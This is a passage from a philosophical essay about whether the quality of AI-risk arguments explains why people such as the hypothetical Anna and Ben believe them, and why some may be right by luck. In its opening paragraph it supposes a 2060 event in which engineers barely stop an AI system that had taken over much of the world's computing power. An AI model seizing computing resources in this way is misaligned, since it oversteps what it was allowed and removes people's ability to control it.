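A philosopher like Newton-Smith will object from the other side. Suppose that in 2060 everyone agrees that the believers were right, perhaps because engineers barely stopped an AI system that had taken over much of the world's computing power. We would want to know how the believers foresaw this when so many clever people did not. Saying that they found the argument rigorous by their own standards would not answer that question, because people have found many mistaken arguments rigorous.

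This objection is correct. To explain why the believers were right, a historian would have to say which of their premises were true and whether their conclusion followed. Newton-Smith makes the same point in his argument from progress. But why Anna believed the conclusion is a separate question, and the events of 2060 can't change its answer. If the historian discovers that Anna was only following her friends, that will still be true after Anna turns out to be right.

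The two answers would be connected if Anna's standards let her reliably tell strong arguments about AI from weak ones. The quality of the argument would then help explain both why she believed it and why she was right. None of these studies tests this. Soares gave one talk, and Field's four readings differed in author, subject and style as well as in quality. So far we know only that hearing the case seems to change some people's minds.

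If Ben turns out to be right instead, a historian will have to examine the quality of his reasoning in the same way. Whichever side is right, some people on it will have been right by luck. For example, a man who has expected every new technology since the 1970s to end the world already believes that AI is dangerous. If it is, the quality of the argument won't explain why he believed it or why he was right.
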